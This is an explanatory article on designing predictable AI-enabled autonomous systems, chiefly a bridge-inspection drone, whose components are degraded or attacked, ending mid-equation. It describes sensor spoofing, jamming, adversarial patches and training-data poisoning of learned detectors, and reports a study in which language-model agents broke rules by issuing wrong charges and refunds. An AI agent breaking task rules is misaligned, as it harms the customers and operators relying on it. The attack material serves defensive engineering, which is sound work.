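# Predictable behaviour in AI-enabled autonomous systems with degraded or compromised components

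## The systems and the problem

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for long stretches without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and undersea survey vehicles. Each depends on many components, such as sensors, computers, motors and network links. Many also depend on components called learned models, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules.

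A component is degraded when it works worse than specified because of wear, weather, damage, interference or overload. It is compromised when an attacker influences it and chooses its errors. A requirement for predictable behaviour means, roughly, that designers must be able to bound in advance what the system will do while some of its components are degraded or compromised. Lancaster University's *Lancaster's Security Institute to lead £3M research node* gives an example from the computer scientist Neeraj Suri, in which an attacker jams a driverless car's satellite signal and the car runs a red light in rush-hour traffic. People still expect the car to protect its occupants and minimise damage around it.

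### The control loop

Most autonomous vehicles run the same loop many times a second. Sensors take measurements, and an estimator combines them into a single description of the vehicle's state. A planner chooses where to go next. A controller works out the motor commands, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure the result. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has this structure, with a "navigator" in the planner's place.

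*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), a collection of drone flight records, represents a drone's state as its position, orientation and velocity in three dimensions. No single sensor measures all of these well, so the estimator is often an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next state from a model of the motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter gives more weight to measurements with smaller assumed errors. Kabaoglu and Sariel consider this reliance on assumed errors a weakness because the right values vary with the hardware and change over time, and manufacturers often publish only averages, if anything.

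The controller has no access to the true state, so it compares the estimated state with the planner's target and drives the difference towards zero. If the estimated height is three metres too high, the controller will hold the drone steadily three metres too low, even though the controller itself is working correctly.

Learned models can sit at several points in this loop. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, calls them learning-enabled components. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* lists classifiers, control policies and learned models of how a system moves as examples. Learned components are often used for perception. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a test in which HRL Laboratories fitted an off-road military vehicle with a learned component that sorted laser-scanner points into ground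 and non-ground, so that the vehicle could find obstacles. Errors at this stage can be harder to tolerate than a noisy height reading. If a cable is missing from the list of obstacles that the planner receives, the planner may route the vehicle into the cable.

### An inspection drone

One example of an AI-enabled autonomous system is a small drone that photographs the steelwork of a road bridge so that engineers can look for cracks and rust. It carries a satellite navigation receiver, cameras, a barometer that derives height from air pressure, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. A radio link connects it to an operator, and a learned obstacle detector identifies girders, cables and people in the camera images. Any of these parts can go wrong, either by accident or because someone interferes with it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and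 vehicles, divides attacks on sensors into spoofing, which deceives them, and jamming, which disrupts them.

A bridge can block satellite navigation signals, as can city buildings and dense forest, which *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) lists among the places where reception suffers. An attacker can also replace the real signals with false ones. Civil drones use unencrypted signals, and according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025), a spoofer only needs to send a false signal slightly stronger than the real one. The receiver then computes its position from the false signal.

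The estimator adds up the inertial unit's acceleration readings to get speed and position, so small measuring errors accumulate and the result drifts. Sound can cause worse errors, because the sensors contain tiny moving parts that resonate, typically at 15 to 25 kilohertz. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes how sound at those frequencies makes the sensors register accelerations that never happened.

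A drone's barometer measures air pressure to estimate altitude, but weather, gusts and the drone's own rotors disturb that pressure. An attacker can also feed false readings into the altitude calculation. This is one of several attacks described in *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)* (2020), a survey of ways to stop drones.

*Cameras.* Glare, darkness or a dirty lens spoils the image. An attacker can project a false object into the camera's view.

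*Radio link.* Steel between the drone and the operator weakens the signal. An attacker who intercepts the link can inject commands. The counter-drone survey reports an experiment in which researchers did this.

The obstacle detector can perform worse when its images differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, a model trained on bare steel may do badly with scaffolding wrapped in netting. According to DARPA's page on *SABER*, a programme that tests military AI against attack, attackers can compromise such a model by poisoning its training data or by placing a misleading printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, in the scene.

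The evidence for these problems is uneven. Kabaoglu and Sariel collected 1,396 logs of real flights with no artificial faults added, and sorted the anomalies into four groups: mechanical and electrical, external position, global position, and altitude. They warn that hundreds of flights may pass before one anomaly occurs naturally. The logs total a little over 52 hours, or about two minutes a flight, so they provide little evidence about slow deterioration over a long inspection. DARPA observes that most tests of attacks on learned models took place under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

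### From fault to failure

A degraded or compromised component does not always lead to a bad outcome. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard terms for what happens in between. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years before some input activates them.

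The chain repeats from component to component, because the failure of one part is a fault for the part that depends on it. Spoofing of the bridge drone shows the steps:

1. The receiver accepts any signal in the right format. This is a dormant internal fault, and Avižienis and colleagues call it a vulnerability because it lets an external fault do harm.
2. Someone on the riverbank transmits a false signal. In the same vocabulary an attack is a malicious external fault.
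3. The receiver computes a position four metres east of the true one. The wrong position is an error.
4. The receiver sends that position to the estimator. The receiver has now failed, and its failure is a fault for the estimator.
5. The estimate shifts east. The controller compensates by moving the drone west.
6. The drone hits a girder. Now the whole system has failed.

*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), a study of another open-source autopilot, expresses the third and fourth steps as a formula. The satellite reading is *z* = *h*(*x*) + *a* + *v*, where *x* is the true state, *h*(*x*) is what a perfect sensor would read in that state, *v* is ordinary noise, and *a* is whatever the attacker adds, such as a constant offset, a slow drift or a replay of old data. Without an attack, *a* is zero and a well-tuned filter handles *v*.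 During an attack, *a* can gradually pull the filter's estimate away from the true state.

Many errors never cause a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The first is redundancy. A gust may shift the barometer's height reading by two metres, for example, but the height estimate also uses the satellite receiver and the inertial unit, which keep it roughly correct. The second is that the system may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it before it causes a failure. The drone traffic survey describes attackers who undermine redundancy by falsifying satellite and inertial data together, so that the false position masks the inertial anomaly.

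Usage varies between fields. Kabaoglu and Sariel reserve "failure" for a permanent loss of function, whereas Avižienis and colleagues allow for a service that fails and then recovers. Kabaoglu and Sariel also call a deviation from expected behaviour an *anomaly*, whether or not it points to a fault.

### Safety, security and mission delivery

The bridge drone must provide safety, security and mission delivery, and whether an event counts as a failure depends on which of these is in question. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, so the drone must injure nobody and do no serious damage. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means that outsiders cannot read the drone's data, alter its software or commands, or deny its use to the people entitled to it. Mission delivery means finishing the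 task, here taking a full set of usable photographs. The nearest term to this in the 2004 taxonomy is reliability, the continuity of correct service.

A drone can lose any one of these and keep the others. A thief who copies the photographs over the radio link breaches security, but the flight stays safe and the engineers still get them. A gust that throws the drone onto a passer-by causes a safety failure without any attacker.

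The aims also conflict. If the drone loses its satellite signal under the bridge, landing at once on a clear stretch of bank is safe for the drone but abandons the inspection. If it always reacts this way, anyone with a jammer can stop every inspection of the bridge without damaging anything. DARPA's *ANSR*, the page of a later research programme, describes the same conflict for learned models in general. A backup that takes over whenever the model falters keeps the system safe, but frequent takeovers compromise the mission.

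Landing can hurt security too, because whoever forced the drone down can reach it on the riverbank, along with its photographs and any stored encryption keys. A drone with security strict enough to reject every signal it could not authenticate would lose much of civil satellite navigation, and its other sensors might not be good enough to finish the job under a bridge.

Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that conflict and require trade-offs. They add that no system is totally safe, secure or reliable, so each attribute is a matter of degree. A requirement that the drone stay safe and secure and always finish its task is therefore incomplete until someone decides which aim to relax and under what conditions.

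### Where the requirement comes from

Two public research programmes stated the requirement in nearly these terms. DARPA announced the first, Assured Autonomy, on 16 August 2017. One of its aims was to "enhance the predictability of autonomous systems" such as driverless vehicles and drones (DARPA, 2017). According to the programme's page, this was needed because widely used machine-learning techniques are "inherently unpredictable" and lack the mathematics to guarantee correctness, while defence applications "require predictable behavior and strong assurance".

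Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, argued that existing safety practice could not fill the gap. Its standards were developed for systems that have a human in the loop and stop learning once they enter service. DARPA judged that the obvious alternative, running a system until its accident record matched that of human operators, would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Assured Autonomy instead pursued "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional case for safety at design time, then monitor and update it during operation.

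C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants self piloted vehicles to drive smarter* (2017) reported a three-phase plan running until 2022. The first phase lasted 18 months and ended with demonstrations on an aircraft, a land vehicle and an undersea vehicle. In the aircraft test, software with a learned component controlled a small plane as it taxied. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera feed, a safety routine stopped the plane until it could safely resume. Stopping is an easier response on a taxiway than in flight. DARPA's account does not include the number of trials or failures, and Neema said the second phase would work on better coverage of hazards and robustness to changing environments.

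The British programme came three years later, when UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, set up a group of research "nodes" on trustworthy autonomous systems. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists nodes for functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, trust, verifiability and security. Lancaster University led the security node, TAS-S, in partnership with Cranfield University, and Suri was the node's first principal investigator. Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* gives the project's dates as 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024 and its funding as £3,011,796.

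TAS-S's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* set the objective of "predictable, scalable and composable" security in "uncontrolled and dynamic" environments. In ordinary engineering usage, scalable security still works as systems grow, and composable security lets engineers build assurance for a whole system from assurance for its parts. The node also wanted "safe and secure" mission functionality despite any cyber-physical disruption. Taken literally, that aim is too broad, because no design can tolerate every fault. Avižienis and colleagues therefore expect a specification to name the classes of fault a system will face and the environment it will work in.

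The node's results were more specific than its objective. The node produced 62 publications, according to its final report (TAS-S, 2024). Their contributions include a method for navigating by camera and inertial unit without satellite signals, techniques for detecting and mitigating attacks on a runway landing system, and an extension to a proof tool that helps engineers verify the safety of machines with continuous motion.

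Some of this work continued under other names. In February 2024, Newcastle University (2024) announced the National Edge AI Hub, which it leads. The hub studies how cyber disturbances affect data quality and AI that runs close to where the data is produced. Lancaster University's *Edge AI hub receives £500k funding for research into cyber threats* lists Suri as a co-investigator. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew lessons for policy and practice from the wider Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme.

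DARPA later started three related programmes. The first, ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), was announced in June 2022 (DARPA, 2022). ANSR, which Neema also conceived, combines learned models with explicit logical reasoning. Its definition of a trustworthy system includes being "predictable with respect to some specification", which is narrower than the 2017 wording because it ties prediction to a written standard. SABER followed in March 2025. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes it as a 24-month effort to learn which laboratory attacks work in the field by attacking AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic conditions. The newest programme is CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), for which DARPA invited proposals in February 2026. More than eight years after the launch of Assured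 Autonomy, DARPA's *CLARA* still describes systems centred on machine learning as having "typically" weak assurance.

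## What makes behaviour predictable

Predictability is how narrowly and how correctly someone can bound a system's behaviour in advance, given a stated set of uncertainties. An engineer who predicts that the bridge drone will stay within 100 kilometres of the bridge is almost certainly right, but that bound is too wide to help protect people underneath. A bound of ten centimetres around the planned path is narrow enough to be useful, but a strong gust may push the drone outside it. A system's behaviour envelope is the set of behaviours that its designers can guarantee it will stay within.

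### A template for definitions

Real-time computing deals with programs, such as motor controllers, whose answers must be both correct and on time. The field has had several competing definitions of predictability, and Grund, Reineke and Wilhelm (2011) proposed a common form for them in *A Template for Predictability Definitions with Supporting Evidence*. Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case performance for real-time systems*, list the three parts of that form as the property to predict, the source of the uncertainty, and a measure of quality.

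Grund and colleagues applied the template to a program's execution time. This time varies with the input data and with the state of the processor when the program starts. Their measure of quality is a ratio:

predictability = shortest possible time ÷ longest possible time

If the drone's control program takes between 2 and 5 milliseconds, the ratio is 0.4. If every run takes 5 milliseconds, the ratio is 1, which counts as perfect predictability.

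Schoeberl and colleagues object that engineers rarely know a program's true shortest and longest running times. Modern processors are so complex that analysts can usually compute only a safe upper limit on the longest time. For the drone's program, an analyst might prove that no run exceeds 7 milliseconds without discovering that the true maximum is 5. Grund and colleagues hold that the ratio is a property of the system, whether or not anyone can analyse it. They may be right, but a designer cannot use an unknown ratio in a safety argument.

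The processor with the better ratio can also be the wrong choice. Suppose a simpler processor runs the same program in 9 to 10 milliseconds. Its ratio of 0.9 is much better, but it will miss every deadline if the motors need a new command every 8 milliseconds. The less predictable processor will meet them all because its proven limit is 7 milliseconds. Schoeberl and colleagues make this point with different hypothetical processors, and conclude that engineers should compare proven limits, averaged over a standard set of programs.

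Single-path code is compiled to follow the same steps whatever its input. For example, each loop always runs the maximum number of times. On a suitable processor, every run then takes the same amount of time, but so far these programs have performed worse than conventional ones. Making behaviour more uniform often reduces performance in this way.

### The drone's position without satellite navigation

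The same template works for movement. Suppose the drone is hovering five metres from a girder when the steel blocks its satellite signal, and it has only its inertial unit to track its horizontal position. The property to predict is the distance *d* between its true position and its planned position, *t* seconds after the loss. There are four sources of uncertainty:

- *p*, the error in the estimated position at the moment of loss
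- *w*, the distance a gust can push the drone before the controller corrects it
- *v*, the error in the estimated speed at the moment of loss
- *a*, a constant error in the measured acceleration

In the worst case all four errors point the same way, and

*d*(*t*) = *p* + *w* + *vt* + ½*at*²

As an illustration, let *p* be 1 metre, *w* half a metre, *v* 0.1 metres per second and *a* 0.05 metres per second squared. The drone will be within about 2.6 metres of its planned position after five seconds, within 5 metres after ten seconds, and within 27 metres after thirty seconds. The designers can therefore promise that the drone will not hit the girder during the first ten seconds, but not after that.

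The ratio that Grund and colleagues used for timing would not help here. The errors might cancel out, so the smallest possible distance is zero, which makes the ratio zero however good the drone is. The radius of the circle, or the number of seconds before the circle reaches something solid, is a better measure of quality.

The promise also depends on which uncertainties the designers list. If a spoofer might have been shifting the position estimate by up to four metres before the signal vanished, *p* rises to 5 metres. The circle then has a radius of 5.5 metres at the moment of loss, and the designers cannot promise anything about the girder. The drone's behaviour is less predictable, even though its hardware has not changed, because the list now includes an attacker. A requirement that leaves out this list is ambiguous, since the same drone may meet it under one list and fail it under another.

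### Guarantees, degrees and averages

Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990), in *What is predictability for real-time systems?*, gave an early definition based on guarantees. They called a static system predictable if 100% of its tasks would meet their deadlines over its whole life. For a dynamic system, where the workload changes, they kept that guarantee for critical tasks and accepted statistical estimates of overall performance. On the drone, motor commands would always have to arrive on time, but the software that compresses photographs could occasionally run late.

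Later definitions for AI mostly treat predictability as a matter of degree. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define it by how well someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Under their definition, both correct and incorrect outcomes are predictable if people could foresee them when they deployed the system. They warn that a system free of design errors may still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. For example, a drone told to finish quickly might take a permitted short cut just above a crowded footpath.

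Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, also considers predictability a matter of degree, but adds that the anticipated behaviour must yield "the intended result". A drone that always turns left when told to turn right is unpredictable by that definition but highly predictable in Taddeo and colleagues' usage, and an operator who knew about the fault could fly it. Their usage is more helpful for systems with degraded or compromised components, because designers often have to foresee behaviour that nobody intended.

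The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) gives predictability its own entry under trustworthiness, separate from those for robustness, reliability, resilience and explainability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predictability as a research field, paraphrases the standard's idea of predictability as a property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about the outcome.

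"The outcome" can mean several things. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical, operational and outcome predictability. Roughly, technical predictability concerns whether the drone's obstacle detector finds cables as often as it did in testing. Operational predictability concerns the drone's individual actions, such as which side of a pillar it will pass. Outcome predictability concerns the effects on the bridge and the people near it. Even if the detector performs exactly as tested, the operator still doesn't know which side of the pillar the drone will pass.

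*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* offers a mathematical definition. It concerns "validity indicators", which are measurable results such as whether a trip ends safely, and not every movement along the way. Unpredictability *Q* is

*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)]

Here *v* is the actual result and *p̂* is a predictor's probability for each possible result. *S* is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets worse, and E is the average over the situations the system meets. The minimum is over all predictors that someone could build with a fixed amount of data, computing power and time, so *Q* is the average penalty of the best of these predictors. Suppose a trip succeeds 70% of the time and nothing observable distinguishes successful trips from failed ones. The best forecast is 0.7 every time, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which more data, computing power or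 time would not reduce.

The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary driverless cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. Car A's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so its passengers can tell in advance which journeys to avoid. Cars E and F have the same average but show no simple pattern, so their passengers cannot easily predict which journeys will go badly.

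However, an average penalty is a poor basis for promises about attacks, because it depends on situations arising with some known frequency, and an attacker looks for the situations in which the forecast fails. A drone could have a very low *Q* over a thousand ordinary flights and still behave in a way nobody foresaw when someone spoofs its receiver. The circle around the hovering drone is a bound, because it covers every combination of the listed errors, however rare. Averages suit wear and weather, for which records exist, but designers need a bound for a compromised component.

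### Determinism, reliability and other related properties

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for predictability. For example, a deterministic neural network might label an image "clear path", but label it "cable" if one pixel becomes slightly brighter. Anyone with the exact image could compute the label. Nobody has that image before the flight, though, so nobody can foresee it. In the formula above, a fully deterministic system has a *Q* of zero if every computable predictor is allowed, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice.

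A security robot might pick every turn at random but be unable to leave a fenced yard. Its route is not deterministic, and an observer cannot guess the next turn. People outside the fence can still predict that it will stay in the yard, which is what matters to them. A definition of predictable behaviour therefore has to start by naming the property being predicted.

In engineering, *reliability* is the chance that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated time and in stated conditions. A drone that completes 9,999 flights out of 10,000 is very reliable, but an operator cannot tell from that number whether it will land gently or fly into traffic on the remaining flight. UNIDIR (2021) describes failures of autonomous systems that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", which it calls known unknowns. A second drone might fail on every flight in winds above 40 kilometres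 an hour, and on no others. It would be much less reliable in a windy year, but an operator could avoid the failures by checking the weather forecast. Wallach argues that the need to define predictability arose because reliability was no longer enough for judging increasingly autonomous machines.

A robust system keeps working acceptably when conditions change. The drone that cannot cope with wind is not robust, but it is useful because its operator can tell when it will work. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions in which people can expect valid results the "validity envelope". A behaviour envelope, by contrast, describes what the system does. Robustness can reduce predictability. A drone that improvises a new route each time it meets a failed motor, a blocked path or a lost signal may finish nearly every inspection, but the people below cannot tell where it will fly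 next.

Explainability and predictability support each other, but they are different properties. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can explain it afterwards. Investigators might establish exactly which reflection made a drone's obstacle detector miss a cable and still be unable to say which reflections will cause the next miss. Conversely, an operator may learn from experience that a drone always drifts left near a certain pier without knowing why. Explanations help with prediction when they reveal a cause that engineers can look for in advance.

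A system can also be predictably dangerous. For example, a drone programmed to climb at full power whenever it loses its radio link will hit the deck every time it loses the link under a bridge. A system that always produces the worst possible result has a *Q* of zero, just like one that always produces the best. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes looking for systems that combine good results with low unpredictability, and accepts that designers may have to trade some of one for the other. The drone's designers must first show that everything in the behaviour envelope is acceptable, and then show separately that the drone stays inside it.

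### Predictable to whom

A designer, an operator and a bystander have very different means of forecasting what the drone will do. The designer has the source code, flight logs and weeks of computing time. The operator has a screen and perhaps a few seconds. The bystander can only watch the drone. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that predictability is not a static or universally measurable quality, because it depends on people's capacity to understand the system and on the environment. *Q* also varies between observers, since a smaller budget generally means a worse forecaster.

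How designers should express the envelope depends on who needs to predict the drone's behaviour. Suppose that, after losing its satellite signal, the drone hovers for ten seconds and then descends to whichever landing site its software scores highest. A designer with the scoring rule and the sensor data can work out exactly which site that is. The operator cannot do so in ten seconds, but can respond well if the screen shows the chosen site. The walker needs something simpler, such as a rope around each landing site and a guarantee that the drone stays at least ten metres above the path.

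An envelope can thus be exact and still be useless to the person at risk. A designer may be satisfied with a proof that runs to hundreds of pages, but an operator needs a rule short enough to remember under pressure. Spazian and colleagues warn that users find it harder to anticipate a system as it and its environment become more complex. A slightly wider envelope that the operator can understand may therefore be safer than a narrow one that changes with every sensor reading.

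### Predictable to an attacker

Attackers can exploit predictable behaviour. If the drone always lands on the east bank after losing its satellite signal, a thief can jam the signal and catch the drone there. This is an argument for making a secure system's responses hard for opponents to predict.

The usual reply is to fix the envelope and vary the choices inside it, as with the robot in the fenced yard. The designers might clear four landing sites and have the drone pick one at random. They can still promise that it will land at one of the four within a minute, which is what the operator and the walkers need. A thief with one net then has a one in four chance of waiting at the right site.

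Choosing among four landing sites at random gives limited protection because the thief can try again. After five forced landings, the chance of having guessed right at least once is about 76%. A thief who can watch the drone come down and run to the site does not need to guess. The designers must also check and clear four sites instead of one, and under some bridges there may be only one. The choice must also be hard to predict, which rules out a fixed rotation.

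The objection therefore has some merit, but it applies mainly to fixed choices. Making the drone less predictable to a thief cannot justify leaving the envelope undefined, because people near the bridge would then lose their protection. The envelope should also remain acceptable if the attacker knows it, since anyone who has watched a few inspections can learn where the drone lands.

### Measuring predictability in AI agents

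The most detailed recent measurements come from software agents, not vehicles. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models acted as agents, using tools such as web browsers and databases to complete tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and reasoning tasks. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors.

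Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. They left out deliberate attacks, so the results cover only natural variation and accidental faults. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups from these runs. They use "reliability" to cover all four groups, which is broader than its classical meaning.

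| Group | Metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions and similar cost across runs | Outcomes often differed between runs; the mix of actions was steadier than their order |
| Robustness | Accuracy retained after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Most models coped well with faults and formats; the effect of rewording varied widely |
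| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of tasks without rule violations, and severity of violations | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the commonest violation |

The predictability metrics measure whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. After finishing a task, each agent gave a number from 0 to 100 for how confident it was that its answer was correct. *Calibration* compares those numbers with actual success rates. The researchers sorted the answers into *B* groups by confidence and computed

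*P*cal = 1 − Σ (*n_b* ÷ *N*) × |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|

where *N* is the total number of answers, *n_b* the number in group *b*, *ȳ_b* the share of them that were right and *c̄_b* their average confidence. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and zero. The weighted gap is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the calibration score is 0.91.

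*Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It is the share of all pairs, each made of one success and one failure, in which the success had the higher confidence:

*P*AUROC = (pairs in which the success had higher confidence) ÷ (*n*succ × *n*fail)

Here *n*succ and *n*fail are the numbers of successes and failures. If an agent has confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 on two successes and 0.8 and 0.3 on two failures, the success has the higher confidence in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the score is 0.75. The Brier score combines the two ideas by subtracting the average squared error of the confidences from 1.

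A system that must hand over control when it is likely to fail needs discrimination, the ability to pick out the tasks it will fail, as well as calibration. An obstacle detector that is right on 95% of images and reports 95% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the drone no basis for choosing which images to distrust. Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, recent models had become better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at discrimination, and some of the newest had become worse. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved from a low starting level. For most models, setting aside low-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These results come from familiar test conditions, and calibration can deteriorate under distribution shift.

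Confidence of this kind is narrower than a bound on behaviour, because a report that an answer is 60% likely to be right does not limit what happens if it is wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes anticipative predictors, which work before a system runs, from reactive ones, which judge its output afterwards. The agents gave their confidence after finishing, so the study measured reactive prediction. Reactive prediction would be useful for a single camera image, which the planner can discard before the drone moves, but it would come too late for a whole flight.

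The consistency group is in some ways closer to the everyday meaning of predictability. The outcome consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Outcomes varied even though the researchers had turned off the random sampling that language models normally use, wherever the model allowed it. Possible causes include rounding differences in the hardware and changes in server load. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

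Reliability improved only slightly over the two years of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would solve the problem, since an agent that is always right is also consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence, but they note that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can avoid, while the other may fail on a different set each time.

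The strong fault-handling scores need the most caution when applied to drones. About 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, refused requests or network failures, all of which are obvious when they occur. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty responses. None was a complete, well-formed but false answer, which is what a spoofed satellite receiver produces.

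## Random faults, deliberate attacks and how many can be tolerated

Designers can predict much more about a broken satellite receiver than a spoofed one, even though both can send the drone the same wrong height, because records show how often such faults occur. An attacker chooses when the error occurs, how large it is, and which other components go wrong at the same time. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, concludes that the risk from random errors can be bounded because they occur at some rate, which an attacker's errors do not have. If that is right, a guarantee based on fault rates does not cover attacks.

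### Rates and worst cases

Suppose the drone takes its height from three satellite receivers and uses the middle reading, or median. Each receiver fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. The median can go badly wrong only if at least two receivers fail on the same flight. There are three possible pairs, so this happens on about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 flights in a million

Now suppose someone on the riverbank transmits a false signal on the frequency that all three receivers use. All three compute the same false height, so the median is wrong every time the attacker does this. Adding ten more receivers would not help.

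The figure of 3 in a million is less reliable than it looks, even for random faults. Engineers would need about a million flights without a double failure to confirm it with 95% confidence, so they multiply the individual failure rates instead. This is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components, can also happen by accident. If a flaw in the receivers' shared software stops all three on one flight in 10,000, the total rises to about 103 flights in a million, more than thirty times the original figure. The designers can still estimate a failure rate, because nobody times an accidental flaw to take effect when the drone is beside a girder.

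If designers also assigned a rate to attacks, such as one spoofed flight in 10,000, it would change with the price of transmitters, with what an attacker could gain, and with the design itself, because a known weakness attracts attackers. Flights are also not independent trials, because a method that works on one drone works on every drone of the same model. An insurer might still need such a rate, but an operator could not use it to predict what the drone will do during an attack.

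It can be impossible to tell from the outside whether a fault is random or deliberate. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a study of groups of robots that have to agree on what they observe, reports that a robot that sends wrong observations because of a dirty sensor looks the same as one that sends them to mislead the group. Malicious robots can do more damage, however, because they can coordinate and time their actions to exploit faults in other robots. Designers who cannot tell the two kinds of fault apart therefore have to plan for deliberate attacks.

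### Limits on the attacker

Real attackers have limited money, access and knowledge, so it is partly right to object that planning for the worst case means preparing for an opponent who does not exist. No design can survive an attacker who controls every component. Bagchi, Narayanan and Kott (2023) note in *Assured autonomy* that secure distributed protocols give acceptable guarantees only as long as attacks are bounded in number or intensity.

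Researchers who prove guarantees against attackers therefore state what the attacker cannot do. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) limit the number of sensors under attack but allow false readings of any size. They mention limiting the attacker's energy as a possible refinement but do not pursue it. They also assume that the attacker does not switch sensors, which is reasonable if capturing a sensor takes much longer than estimating the drone's state. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) allow the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system, but no advance knowledge of random noise.

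These limits make a guarantee possible again, though not one based on failure rates. Instead of assuming that each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, the designers assume that an attacker can corrupt at most *q* sensors at once, and they guarantee a result whatever those sensors report. The objection is therefore a reason to choose *q* carefully, but it does not justify returning to failure rates.

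*q* should reflect how many components one attacker can reach. One transmitter can corrupt three receivers on the same frequency, so a design that relies on them has to allow for *q* = 3. If the designers replace two of the receivers with a barometer and a laser altimeter, the same transmitter corrupts only one sensor. Accidental faults also count towards *q*. A design for *q* = 1 covers an iced-up barometer or a spoofed receiver, but not both on the same flight, and an attacker could wait for icing conditions before spoofing the receiver.

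### Voting among three sensors

Suppose the barometer and the laser give heights of 50 and 51 metres, and an attacker makes the satellite receiver give 80. The mean is about 60 metres, which is much too high, but the median is 51. If the attacker raises the false reading to 800 metres, the mean rises to about 300 and the median stays at 51.

If the attacker makes two sensors read 80, the readings become 50, 80 and 80, and the median is 80. A rule that throws out the reading furthest from the others would throw out the 50, which is the only correct reading.

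An attacker who controls one of the three sensors can move the median anywhere between the two honest readings, 50 and 51, but no false reading can move it outside that range. So if honest sensors are never wrong by more than two metres, neither is the median. The same bound holds with more sensors, as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of them.

Simple voting needs several components that measure the same thing and make errors independently. Three learned obstacle detectors, for example, may share errors, which makes their agreement less informative. Most of the drone's sensors also measure different things, so engineers need a more general result to find out how many corrupted sensors such a mixture can tolerate.

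### The 2*q* theorem

Fawzi and colleagues describe the system with two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

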